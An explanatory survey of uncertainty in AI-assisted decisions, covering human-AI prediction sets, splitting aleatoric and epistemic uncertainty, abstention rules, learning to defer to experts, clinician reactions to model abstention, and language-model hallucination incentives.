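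The 2022 proposal found the best level with a simplified model of how experts choose, and was tested in simulations. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, instead try several levels on real users and drop the levels that do worse. They speed up the search by assuming that a user who picks the true answer from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that contained it. Each response then also gives information about levels that were not tried on that user.

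In a test of this approach, 2,751 people made 194,407 predictions about photographs with 16 possible labels. One version of the system required people to choose a label from the prediction set, and the other encouraged them to do so but allowed any label. People were more accurate when restricted to the set. But the restriction also prevents them from being right whenever the set omits the correct label. If a change in the photographs reduced coverage, the share of sets that contain the correct label, to 60%, people could be right at most 60% of the time overall, however obvious the answers were.

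Higher average accuracy can also hide harm in individual cases. Of the 50 cases in the example where the set omits the truth, the user might have got 30 right on her own. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm and give a method for keeping it below a chosen rate, here 3%. They estimate the rate from predictions people made without help, using a similar unverifiable assumption about smaller sets. In data from two studies with human participants, they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

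Conformal sets are also not always the best sets to restrict people to. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) gives an example with three possible answers in which an expert does best when she must choose between the model's second- and third-ranked answers, and is then right 60% of the time. Standard conformal prediction adds answers in the order the model ranks them, so it cannot leave out the first. Its best set in this example contains all three answers, and the expert is then right 49% of the time. Leaving out the first answer makes her wrong whenever it is correct, but including it leads to more errors overall because she tends to choose it when it is wrong.

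### Sets built by person and model together

A doctor could also write her own list of possible diagnoses first and have the model revise it. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, set two requirements for the revision. The revised list must keep the correct diagnosis in a chosen share of the cases where the doctor listed it, such as 95%, and add it in another chosen share of the cases where she missed it, such as 70%.

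They show that, if the true probabilities are known, the smallest sets that meet both requirements use two cut-offs, one for answers on the person's list and one for all others. Their method estimates the first cut-off from past cases where the person's list contained the true answer, and the second from cases where it did not. Otherwise it works like split conformal prediction. If her lists contain the true answer in 72% of cases, the two rates above give a total coverage of about 0.72 × 95% + 0.28 × 70% = 88%.

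The table shows some of their results, with each set's coverage followed by its average size. The "human" lists for the photographs contain the label that most past annotators chose. For the diagnoses, the lists contain up to two conditions and come from a rule-based program that generated records of artificial patients.

| Task and model | Human list | Joint set | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
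| Very noisy photographs, image classifier | 72%, 1.00 | 88%, 1.36 | 88%, 1.48 |
| Less noisy photographs, image classifier | 93%, 1.00 | 98%, 1.43 | 98%, 2.27 |
| Diagnoses, GPT-5 | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.65 | 93%, 1.95 |
| Diagnoses, GPT-4o | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 3.14 | 90%, 9.12 |

The joint sets were smaller than the model's own sets at similar or higher coverage, so the human lists added useful information. With GPT-5, the joint sets were also smaller and more accurate than the human lists. The weaker GPT-4o improved coverage only by making the lists longer. But nobody in these tests made a decision with a joint set, so the tests do not show whether a doctor would choose better with one.

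A real doctor might also change how she writes her lists once she knows that a model will revise them, which would break exchangeability. Noorani and colleagues offer a version that adjusts the cut-offs after each case, loosening them after a miss and tightening them slightly otherwise. Over a long series of cases, it reaches both chosen rates whatever the doctor does, if the true diagnosis becomes known each time. Because those rates are averages, a doctor who always recognises one rare disease could still see the model remove it from her list every time, as long as the model removes few correct diagnoses overall.

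## Does it matter why a model is uncertain?

A large prediction set or a probability can show that a model is uncertain, but not why. Suppose a hospital trains ten models on the same task and averages their forecasts, forming an ensemble. For one patient, all ten models give a 50% chance of illness. For another, five give 0% and five give 100%. The average is 50% for both. If half of the patients of each kind turn out to be ill, the ensemble is calibrated for both kinds, so a calibration check cannot distinguish the two.

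*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone will need a cast. A forecast of 50% may reflect aleatoric uncertainty, meaning that the scan is ambiguous. It may also reflect epistemic uncertainty, meaning that the model cannot distinguish between two diagnoses, one that clearly requires a cast and one that clearly does not.

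### Splitting the entropy

The standard way to separate the two kinds uses entropy, which for a yes-or-no event with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50%. For an ensemble,

entropy of the average forecast = average entropy of the members' forecasts + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which member was right. Mutual information is the epistemic part, how much learning which member is right would reduce the entropy on average.

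| Members' forecasts | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Half 0%, half 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Half 10%, half 90% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

### When is another inquiry worth its cost?

Suppose a doctor scores 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 if she first makes an inquiry that reveals which members are right. If she answers at once, she expects 0.5 in all three cases. When the members are split between 0% and 100%, the inquiry settles the diagnosis and she gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. When they are split between 10% and 90%, she will be right 90% of the time after the inquiry and expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. When they all give 50%, she learns nothing from the inquiry and expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so she should not inquire.

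New measurements could still help in that last case, because they can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. A blood test that settled the diagnosis would be worth 0.1 even if every member gave 50%. A doctor who sees a high aleatoric figure therefore has little reason to find out which member is right, but she may still have good reason to investigate further.

Getting one piece of information can also make another useful. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* gives an abstract example that can be adapted to medicine. Suppose half of all patients are ill, and a testing machine is equally likely to be wired correctly or in reverse. Before the test, knowing the wiring would not help diagnose the patient. After the machine shows "ill", the chance of illness is still 50%, but checking the wiring would now show whether the patient is ill. The test has left the total uncertainty at 1 bit but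 changed all of it from aleatoric to epistemic.

### Does disagreement measure ignorance?

In the Bayesian version of this split, every possible setting of a model's parameters counts as a member, weighted by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the data. The exact calculation is impractical for large neural networks, so researchers approximate it. They may train the same network several times from different random starting values and treat the results as a sample of plausible models. Or they may train one network and run it repeatedly with different random parts switched off, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. They then put the forecasts from either method into the entropy formula.

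Ensemble members differ because of how they were trained, and their differences need not reflect what the data leave unresolved. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* constructs two cases in which the members' disagreement does not match how much the data leave unresolved.

The first can be described using simulated outbreaks. In half of the outbreaks 10% of children are ill, and in the other half 90% are. Half of the adults are ill in every outbreak. For each outbreak, a model sees data on adults only and must then predict whether a child is ill. The adult data don't show which kind of outbreak it is, so the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits, as in the last row of the table above. In an ensemble that represented this properly, half the members would predict a 10% chance that the child is ill and half would predict 90%.

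But training rewards each ensemble member for the forecast with the lowest expected log loss, which is 50%. As training continues, all the members approach that forecast and their disagreement disappears. In an experiment with eight small networks, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits later, while the true value stayed at 0.53 bits. Calibration checks would not reveal this error, because 50% is the correct rate for children across all outbreaks.

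In the second case, a linear model has more parameters than training cases, so many settings fit the data perfectly. Each ensemble member reaches a perfect fit, but which one depends on its random starting values. Doubling the spread of those values quadruples the variance of the members' predictions, even with the same data. The variance is right only if the spread happens to match the uncertainty a Bayesian would have had before seeing the data.

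Both constructions are deliberately simple, and the paper places practical ensembles somewhere between them. It also cites earlier work in which ensembles sample plausible models correctly if their starting values are chosen and they are trained in a particular way. The results are therefore a reason to test an ensemble's disagreement before relying on it, but they don't prove that the disagreement is always meaningless.

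The outbreak example also explains the paper's title. Textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove. In this example, data on more adults would not reduce the 0.53 bits, but data on ten children from the current outbreak would reduce it to less than 0.01 bits. The paper therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce. A hospital cannot tell from a single epistemic score which kind of data to collect.

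### Is the two-way division overloaded?

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) attributes such difficulties to the use of two terms for too many quantities. Researchers use "epistemic uncertainty" for the fall in a model's predictive entropy that unlimited data would bring, for uncertainty about its parameters, and for mutual information. These quantities can differ because, for example, very different parameters may produce the same predictions, so the parameters can remain uncertain after the predictions have settled. "Aleatoric uncertainty" is just as ambiguous and may refer to noise in the training data, noise in the evaluation data, or the average entropy of the ensemble members' forecasts.

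On this view, mutual information is only an estimate of how far entropy would fall with unlimited data, and it relies on the model's own predictions of those data. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested it on models simple enough for exact calculation and found that it could be far from the eventual fall in entropy. It was a better estimate of how much the next observation would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. That may be why it is still useful for choosing which cases to label next, where researchers look only a few steps ahead.

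They propose to start from a decision and its losses instead. The decision-maker picks the action with the lowest expected loss according to the model, and they use that expected loss to measure uncertainty. It equals the variance under squared error and the entropy under log loss. For the doctor who is paid only for correct diagnoses, it is the chance that her best diagnosis is wrong. The value of an inquiry is how much she expects it to reduce this chance, a quantity decision theorists have long called the expected value of information.

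The choice of measure can change the doctor's decision. In both of these ensembles, the two halves are 30 percentage points apart:

| Members' forecasts | Average | Mutual information | Variance between members | Gain from learning which half is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half 35%, half 65% | 50% | 0.07 bits | 0.0225 | 0.15 |
| Half 60%, half 90% | 75% | 0.09 bits | 0.0225 | 0 |

In the second ensemble, both halves give "ill" the higher probability. The doctor would make that diagnosis whichever half was right, so she should not give up 0.1 to find out. In the first ensemble, finding out could change her diagnosis and would raise her accuracy from 50% to 65%. Mutual information is higher for the second ensemble, where finding out is worthless, and the variance is the same for both.

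Besides the losses, the calculation needs a method of learning from new data and a plan for collecting them. Stating the plan removes the confusion in the outbreak example, because sampling more adults has no value while sampling children has a high value. But the true source of future data is usually unknown, so the model has to simulate them. Its errors then carry over into the estimate, and are likely to grow the further ahead the model simulates. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept this, and prefer a rough estimate for a realistic amount of data to a split that assumes an infinite amount.

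### Defences and reinterpretations

Others want to keep the division. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, cite a defence from the same year by Sale and colleagues, who blame the problems on current mathematical frameworks and not on the distinction itself. Alamri and colleagues also start from a loss, but they recover the two kinds of uncertainty from it. They draw outcomes from the members' forecasts and use them to score the true probabilities. The average loss has three parts:

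average loss = bias + disagreement between members + average uncertainty within members

Bias is the distance between the ensemble's average forecast and the true probability. With log loss, the other two terms are the mutual information and average entropy of the standard split. With squared error, they are the variance between members and the average of p(1 − p). The rival measures in the literature would then be compatible, since each follows from a different loss.

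The labels also depend on whether the hospital will use a single member of the ensemble or the average. When the ensemble is split between 0% and 100%, and the hospital will pick one member at random, the disagreement is uncertainty about which model it will get, so the whole bit counts as epistemic. If it will use the average, it has a single model that gives 50%, so the same bit counts as aleatoric, although the total loss is the same.

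This account explains where the measures come from but does not make them more accurate. Nobody can compute the bias without knowing the true probabilities. If all ten members give 0% to a patient whose risk is 40%, both uncertainty terms are zero and the whole error is bias. Alamri and colleagues discuss two other 2026 papers, by Jimenez and colleagues and by Wizgall and colleagues, that count bias as epistemic uncertainty and find that existing estimates respond only weakly to it. Alamri and colleagues reply that this is expected, because in their scheme bias is not uncertainty. Under either definition, the doctor would see zero for both uncertainty estimates and get no warning that the forecast is bad.

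### Testing the split with repeated labels

Ahdritz and colleagues propose a way to check whether a model's split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matches reality. Their models predict a mixture of probabilities, such as "half 0% and half 100%", instead of a single number. A model is higher-order calibrated if, across all cases given the same mixture, the true probabilities are distributed that way. Its aleatoric figure then equals the average aleatoric uncertainty of those cases, and its epistemic figure measures how much their true probabilities vary. With squared error, this variation is their grouping loss.

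One label per scan cannot test this, because half of the labels would be "cast" in either X-ray scenario. Two independent labels per scan can. Suppose two doctors judge each scan separately:

| True probabilities among scans given 50% | Both "cast" | Both "no cast" | Doctors disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Half 0%, half 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half 10%, half 90% | 41% | 41% | 18% |

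Half the rate of disagreement between two labels is the average of p(1 − p), the aleatoric part under squared error. In the last row this is 0.09, leaving 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 for the epistemic part. This split needs only two labels per case. Recovering the full mixture takes more, and the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels per case.

The labels can also correct an ordinary calibrated model. For each forecast value, one collects cases that received that forecast and have several labels each, then replaces the forecast with the observed mixture of label shares. A bound proved by Ahdritz and colleagues implies that about 1,000 scans with two labels each are enough to estimate the two-label mixture for one forecast value to within 0.1, on their measure of distance, with 95% probability. The method makes no assumptions about how the true probabilities are distributed,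 and one can use the same check on an existing ensemble.

It would also catch the failure in the outbreak example. The ensemble gives every child 50% with no disagreement, which implies that two children from the same outbreak should have the same diagnosis half the time, but they would match 82% of the time. Detecting this requires records of children from past outbreaks.

Many medical predictions do not allow repeated labels. Several doctors can read the same X-ray, but whether a patient recovers can be observed only once. Ahdritz and colleagues regard this limit as inherent in the task, since single outcomes cannot separate the two scenarios for a model that treats the scans alike. Repeated labels must also be independent. If the second doctor sees the first one's opinion and tends to agree with it, the scans will look less ambiguous than they are.

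### Acting on the two scores

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) uses the source of a model's uncertainty to decide how to handle each case. In one example, a restaurant review reads "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A model might give a 60% chance that the reviewer liked the service, either because it has seen few phrases like "I suppose" (epistemic uncertainty) or because the remark is ambivalent (aleatoric uncertainty). The system handles a case automatically when both kinds of uncertainty are low and abstains when both are high. If only epistemic uncertainty is high, that is a signal to collect more data, and if only aleatoric uncertainty is high, the case goes to a person.

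Its epistemic score is the variance between several predictors, and its aleatoric score comes from a separate output trained to predict how much human annotators disagree. With one small language model on restaurant reviews, the aleatoric score correlated at 0.74 with how often annotators marked an attribute as "unknown", compared with 0.35 for a standard ensemble. The correlation was only 0.41 on toxic posts and 0.18 on emotions in comments. Since the system learned from annotator disagreement, its advantage on this measure is unsurprising.

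The epistemic score is harder to validate. Mukherjee and colleagues compare it with the model's errors, and found correlations of 0.25, 0.23 and 0.09 in the same three tests. Errors are an imperfect standard, because a model that correctly assigns 60% probability to its answers on ambiguous remarks will be wrong on 40% of them even if it has no epistemic uncertainty. Using separate parts of the model for the two scores prevents them from being the same number, but it does not ensure that each measures the kind of uncertainty it is named after.

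Mukherjee and colleagues also test whether the scores help to choose which intermediate predictions to replace with the correct values. This test measures the system's accuracy after correction, but it does not show whether people make better decisions when they see the two scores separately instead of a single probability.

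## When should a model abstain or hand a case to a person?

Mukherjee and colleagues' system abstains or hands the case to a person when its uncertainty is high, but someone has to set the threshold. The choice depends on the consequences of a mistake and of leaving a case unanswered. Researchers call it selective prediction when a model answers some cases and abstains on the rest.

### Chow's rule

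Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and abstaining costs 0.2 because a doctor then has to spend time on the case. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. The model should therefore answer when 1 − p is at most 0.2, which means at a confidence of 0.8 or more. If abstaining costs c, the model should answer when

p ≥ 1 − c

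This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). With only two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so abstaining is never worthwhile if the penalty for it is more than 0.5.

Some errors are worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* accounts for this with the rule that a model should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. Suppose the loss is 10 for missing an illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.2 for abstaining. Answering "healthy" is then better than abstaining only if the probability of illness is below 2%, and answering "ill" is better only if it is above 80%. The model should abstain on everyone in between.

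The rule compares a probability with a loss, so a wrong probability can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.9 on 1,000 cases but is right on only 700. It answers them all, because 0.9 is above the cut-off of 0.8, and its 300 errors give a loss of 300. Abstaining on all 1,000 cases would have given a loss of 200. An underconfident model that reports 0.7 on 1,000 cases but is right on 900 abstains on them all, for a loss of 200, when answering would have given a loss of 100.

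The miscalibration may also differ between classes. If predictions made with 0.9 confidence are correct 90% of the time for eczema but only 70% of the time for melanoma, a single cut-off cannot suit both. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class.

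### Error rate against answer rate

A hospital can see what abstention would achieve by sorting past cases by the model's confidence, from highest to lowest, and gradually lowering the confidence required for an answer. At each level, it records the answer rate (the share of cases the model answers) and the error rate among those answers, then plots the two rates against each other as a curve.

The earlier model was right on all 60 patients for whom it reported 100% confidence and on 30 of the 40 for whom it reported 75%. If it answers only for the first group, an answer rate of 60%, it makes no errors. If it answers for all 100 patients, its error rate is 10%. Forecaster B was also right on 90 of 100 patients, but it reported 90% confidence for each. The hospital could only choose at random which of B's answers to drop, so B's expected error rate would be 10% at every answer rate.

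The curve depends only on how the model ranks its cases. If the first model reported 99% and 95% instead of 100% and 75%, its curve would be the same. But both values are above 0.8, so under Chow's rule the model would answer all 100 cases, and its 10 errors would give a total loss of 10. With the calibrated values, it would abstain on 40 cases, for a total loss of 8.

Calibration matters less if the hospital starts from a fixed workload. If its doctors have time to review 40 of every 100 cases, it can send them the 40 with the lowest confidence, and that choice depends only on how the model ranks the cases. Calibrated confidence still lets the hospital predict the whole curve before it knows any outcomes, because the expected error rate among the answered cases is the average of one minus their confidence.

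### Who benefits from abstention?

A curve for all patients can hide a worse one for some of them. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) discusses models that detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model may learn to recognise the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients without a tube, who may be the ones nobody has diagnosed.

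In a hypothetical population of 1,000 patients with fluid around the lung, 100 have no tube. The model reports 91% confidence for 640 patients and 67% for the other 360, and in this population both figures match its accuracy. With a cut-off of 80%, it answers only the 640 cases with 91% confidence.

| Patients | Right if the model answers everyone | Right if it answers only at 91% confidence |
|---|---|---|
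| With a tube | 780 of 900 (87%) | 570 of 600 (95%) |
| Without a tube | 42 of 100 (42%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All | 822 of 1,000 (82%) | 582 of 640 (91%) |

Abstention raises overall accuracy but lowers it for patients without a tube, because the model is often confident and wrong about them.

Jones and colleagues found similar patterns in five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. They grouped the cases in each dataset by the correct answer and by a misleading clue such as the tube. Average accuracy rose as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy gained less or became less accurate. That group's accuracy fell when models identified hair colour in photographs. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% as the share of cases the model answered fell to 50%, while the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77%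 to 95%.

Jones and colleagues built a benchmark by spreading the same numbers of right and wrong answers over the groups at random. The worst group did substantially worse under real abstention than under this benchmark. When they trained models to perform about equally well across groups before any abstention, abstention improved accuracy in every group. That training requires knowing which group each training case belongs to.

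Accuracy on the cases a model answers measures only part of a group's outcome, because a doctor sees the other cases. If each error counts as a loss of 1 and each abstention as a loss of 0.2, the total loss for the 100 patients without a tube is 58 when the model answers everyone and 28 + 12 = 40 when it abstains on 60 of them. Abstention helps these patients overall, even though the answers they still get are less accurate. Sending all 100 to a doctor would reduce the loss to 20, but one couldn't tell that from the model's confidence.

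### Comparing the model with the expert

Chow's rule gives every abstention the same penalty, as if the person who takes over were equally good at every case. Suppose the model has a 0.8 chance of being right about one patient and the expert has a 0.95 chance, while for a second patient the chances are 0.6 and 0.5. If consulting the expert carries no penalty, she should take the first case and the model should keep the second, even though the model is more likely to be right about the first. A rule that abstains whenever the model's chance is below 0.8 does the opposite and gets 65% of such cases right on average, compared with 77.5% for the better division.

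Training a system to make this comparison is called learning to defer. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes how the system can add any cost of the expert's time to her expected errors. For the first patient, consulting her is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.15.

Training a diagnostic model together with its deferral rule can fit the model to the cases the expert won't handle. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) point out in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that if one model is trained to diagnose and another to predict when the expert will be right, and their confidence is then compared, the first model learns nothing from the expert's strengths. In their example, the expert diagnoses the larger of two groups perfectly, and the model can only separate diagnoses with a straight line. A model trained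 alone fits a compromise line that fails on both groups, whereas joint training can assign the larger group to the expert and fit the line to the smaller one.

Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "defer" as an extra class. The training data contain each patient's true diagnosis and the expert's answer. The system divides a total probability of 1 among the diagnoses and "defer", and training minimises

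loss = −log q(true diagnosis) − log q(defer), with the second term only if the expert was right

Here q is the share that the system gives to an option. When the expert was wrong, only a larger share for the true diagnosis lowers the loss. When she was right, the true diagnosis and "defer" compete. If the expert is right with probability e, the average loss is lowest when each diagnosis gets its true probability divided by 1 + e, and "defer" gets e divided by 1 + e. All the shares have the same divisor, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the best diagnosis. For the two patients above, with two possible diagnoses each, the ideal shares are:

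| Patient | Likelier diagnosis | Other diagnosis | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0.8, expert 0.95 | 0.410 | 0.103 | 0.487 |
| Model 0.6, expert 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.333 |

The proof that this objective leads to the best rule assumes that the system can learn any function, so a real system may not learn that rule.

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that the system's estimate of the expert's chance of being right can exceed 1. The estimate is the share for "defer" divided by one minus that share. For the first patient this gives 0.487/0.513 ≈ 0.95, but nothing in the system prevents a share above 0.5, which gives an estimate above 1. This happened for 39.4% of test images in an experiment with a simulated expert. When Verma and Nalisnick capped these values at 1, the estimates had an ECE of 0.076, and the system gave the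 expert a 100% chance of being right in many cases where the expert could be wrong.

Their alternative trains a separate yes-or-no output for each question: "Is it eczema?", "Is it psoriasis?", "Will the expert be right?" Each output has its own log loss and always lies between 0 and 1. The system defers when the expert's output is the highest. In the same experiment this reduced the ECE to 0.030, and across several tasks accuracy was comparable or better. However, the probabilities of the diagnoses no longer add up to 1. The improvement matters most to a hospital that charges for the expert's time or wants to know the risk that remains after a handover, because both uses require the actual probability that the expert is right, not just how it compares with the other outputs.

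Both methods need the expert's answers on many past cases. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites extensions that handle several experts, allow for missing expert answers, or control how the work is divided.

### Results on medical data

Tests on medical data suggest that deferral can save much of the experts' time. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added a measure of the model's uncertainty to the deferral decision. For pleural effusion, their system deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for a version without that measure. Both had an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms.

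*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system that assesses liver scarring from scans. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Dividing the cases between them reduced the need for radiologist assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%. The paper cites CoDoC, an earlier system that uses a model's confidence scores to combine the strengths of models and radiologists.

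### What people do after a model abstains

Researchers often evaluate deferral by combining a model's answers with answers that experts gave on their own. This assumes that knowing the model has abstained doesn't change an expert's decision.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied how people judge images that a model has deferred to them. They used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, most of which contain no animal. They estimated that a model that deferred 1% of the images would cut checking from about 300 hours a month to about 3. They showed 198 people 80 deferred images and asked whether each contained an animal. The message beside an image stated that the model had deferred, what it had predicted, both or neither.

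| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 58.4% |
| Deferral only | 61.9% |
| All images where the prediction appeared | 57.8% |
| All images where it did not | 60.2% |

People did best when they were told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that this message made them expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, but did not test this explanation.

Seeing the prediction did harm because people and the model tended to fail on the same images. Most people already agreed with the model when it was right, so its prediction could help only a few. More people disagreed with it on the images it got wrong, and they could be misled. Accuracy on those images was 41.9% when people saw only the prediction and 50.6% in the other conditions. The experimenters chose images so that the model was right on exactly half, and they do not expect the same pattern in every task.

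Doctors reacted differently in a later experiment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the clinicians decided on a treatment for each condition. One group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones, showing the message "the model defers to you" instead. The results below concern the conditions where the model's prediction was wrong or the system would withhold it.

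| Setting | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding bad advice stopped the clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments, but they still missed more needed treatments than they did without the model. They had all confirmed beforehand that an abstention did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Some may still have read it as "no", or the predictions that remained visible may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for significance. The clinicians always reviewed the cases without a model first,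 so tiredness could also have contributed.

Clinicians gave 58% of needed treatments in such cases after the model abstained, but records of their unaided decisions would suggest 69%. A system trained on those records would overestimate their performance after an abstention and hand over too many cases. A hospital could avoid this by recording what its clinicians do after the model abstains and training the system on those decisions.

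### Language models and "I don't know"

Language models can abstain by replying "I don't know", but the usual tests don't reward this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is partly why hallucinations (plausible but false statements) persist. In a right-or-wrong test, a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, so guessing always beats abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used this kind of grading.

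They propose to choose a confidence threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. For a threshold of 0.8, the penalty is 4. A right answer then scores 1 point more than abstaining and 5 more than an error, so abstaining costs a fifth as much as an error, as in the example for Chow's rule. Thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 3 and 9.

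Kalai and colleagues also want each test question to include the penalty for errors. Without it, a model can't adjust its caution to the penalty, and only a perfect model could be best for every penalty. Stating the penalty also lets evaluators check whether a model abstains more as the penalty rises.

In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. With a penalty of 3, the instructions made answering worthwhile only if the answer was more than 75% likely to be right, but the negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right.

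The same experiment tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high score would leave it out. With stated penalties, it improved every model's score. These results support the claim that ordinary grading discourages caution, but they do not show how far hallucinations would fall if benchmarks changed, because nobody trained a model on the new scores.

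Some questions have no right answer, such as those that rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. A model should abstain on these no matter how small the penalty for errors is. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included such questions and found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, and made it worse even in mathematics and science, which much of that training covered. This would follow from the argument of Kalai and colleagues if the training rewarded only correct final answers.

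A carefully written instruction made the models abstain more often, but Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that it does not fix a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports instead that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but don't use it to abstain. If so, better incentives could help even without new knowledge, because models already have part of what they need to abstain.

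## Can calibrated confidence mislead a user who has information of her own?

When a model gives an answer, the user has to combine the model's confidence with what she knows herself. Calibration guarantees that someone who sees only the confidence score can do no better than take it at face value. But the guarantee does not cover decisions that also use other information, such as what a doctor learned by examining her patient.

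### Two informative opinions that combine badly

Suppose a model predicts a 40% chance of illness for half of all patients and a 60% chance for the other half. Before the doctor sees the model's prediction, her own confidence that a patient is ill is either low or high. The four combinations of prediction and confidence are equally common. The table shows the share of patients who are ill in each combination.

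| | Doctor's confidence low | Doctor's confidence high | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives 40% | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Model gives 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| All | 45% | 55% | 50% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, and the doctor's confidence is also informative, since illness is more common among the patients she worries about. Yet when the model's confidence and the doctor's are both high, only 40% of patients are ill. This could happen if a harmless condition tends to raise both, while the disease tends to raise only one of them.

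The doctor wants to make as many correct diagnoses as possible, and it seems natural for her to treat higher confidence, whether her own or the model's, as more reason to diagnose illness. If she does so, and she diagnoses illness at one pair of confidence levels, she also diagnoses it at any other pair where neither level is lower. A rule with this property is called monotone. The first three rules below are monotone, and the last is not.

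| The doctor diagnoses illness when | Right diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Her own confidence is high | 55% |
| The model gives 60% | 60% |
| At least one figure is high | 70% |
| Exactly one figure is high | 75% |

No monotone rule does better than 70%. To reach 75%, the user has to call patients healthy when her own judgement and the model's prediction both favour illness.

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that there are infinitely many situations like this one, where the model is perfectly calibrated and the user's confidence is informative, but every monotone rule is worse than the best rule. The proof relies on two groups with the same score, such as the patients at 60% in the example. The true rate of illness is above the doctor's decision threshold in the group where she is less confident, and below it in the group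 where she is more confident. A monotone rule that diagnoses illness in the first group must also diagnose it in the second, so every monotone rule gets at least one group wrong.

Whether the doctor loses anything also depends on her treatment threshold. If she should treat above a 30% risk, she would treat in every combination except the one with a 10% risk. That rule is monotone, so she loses nothing.

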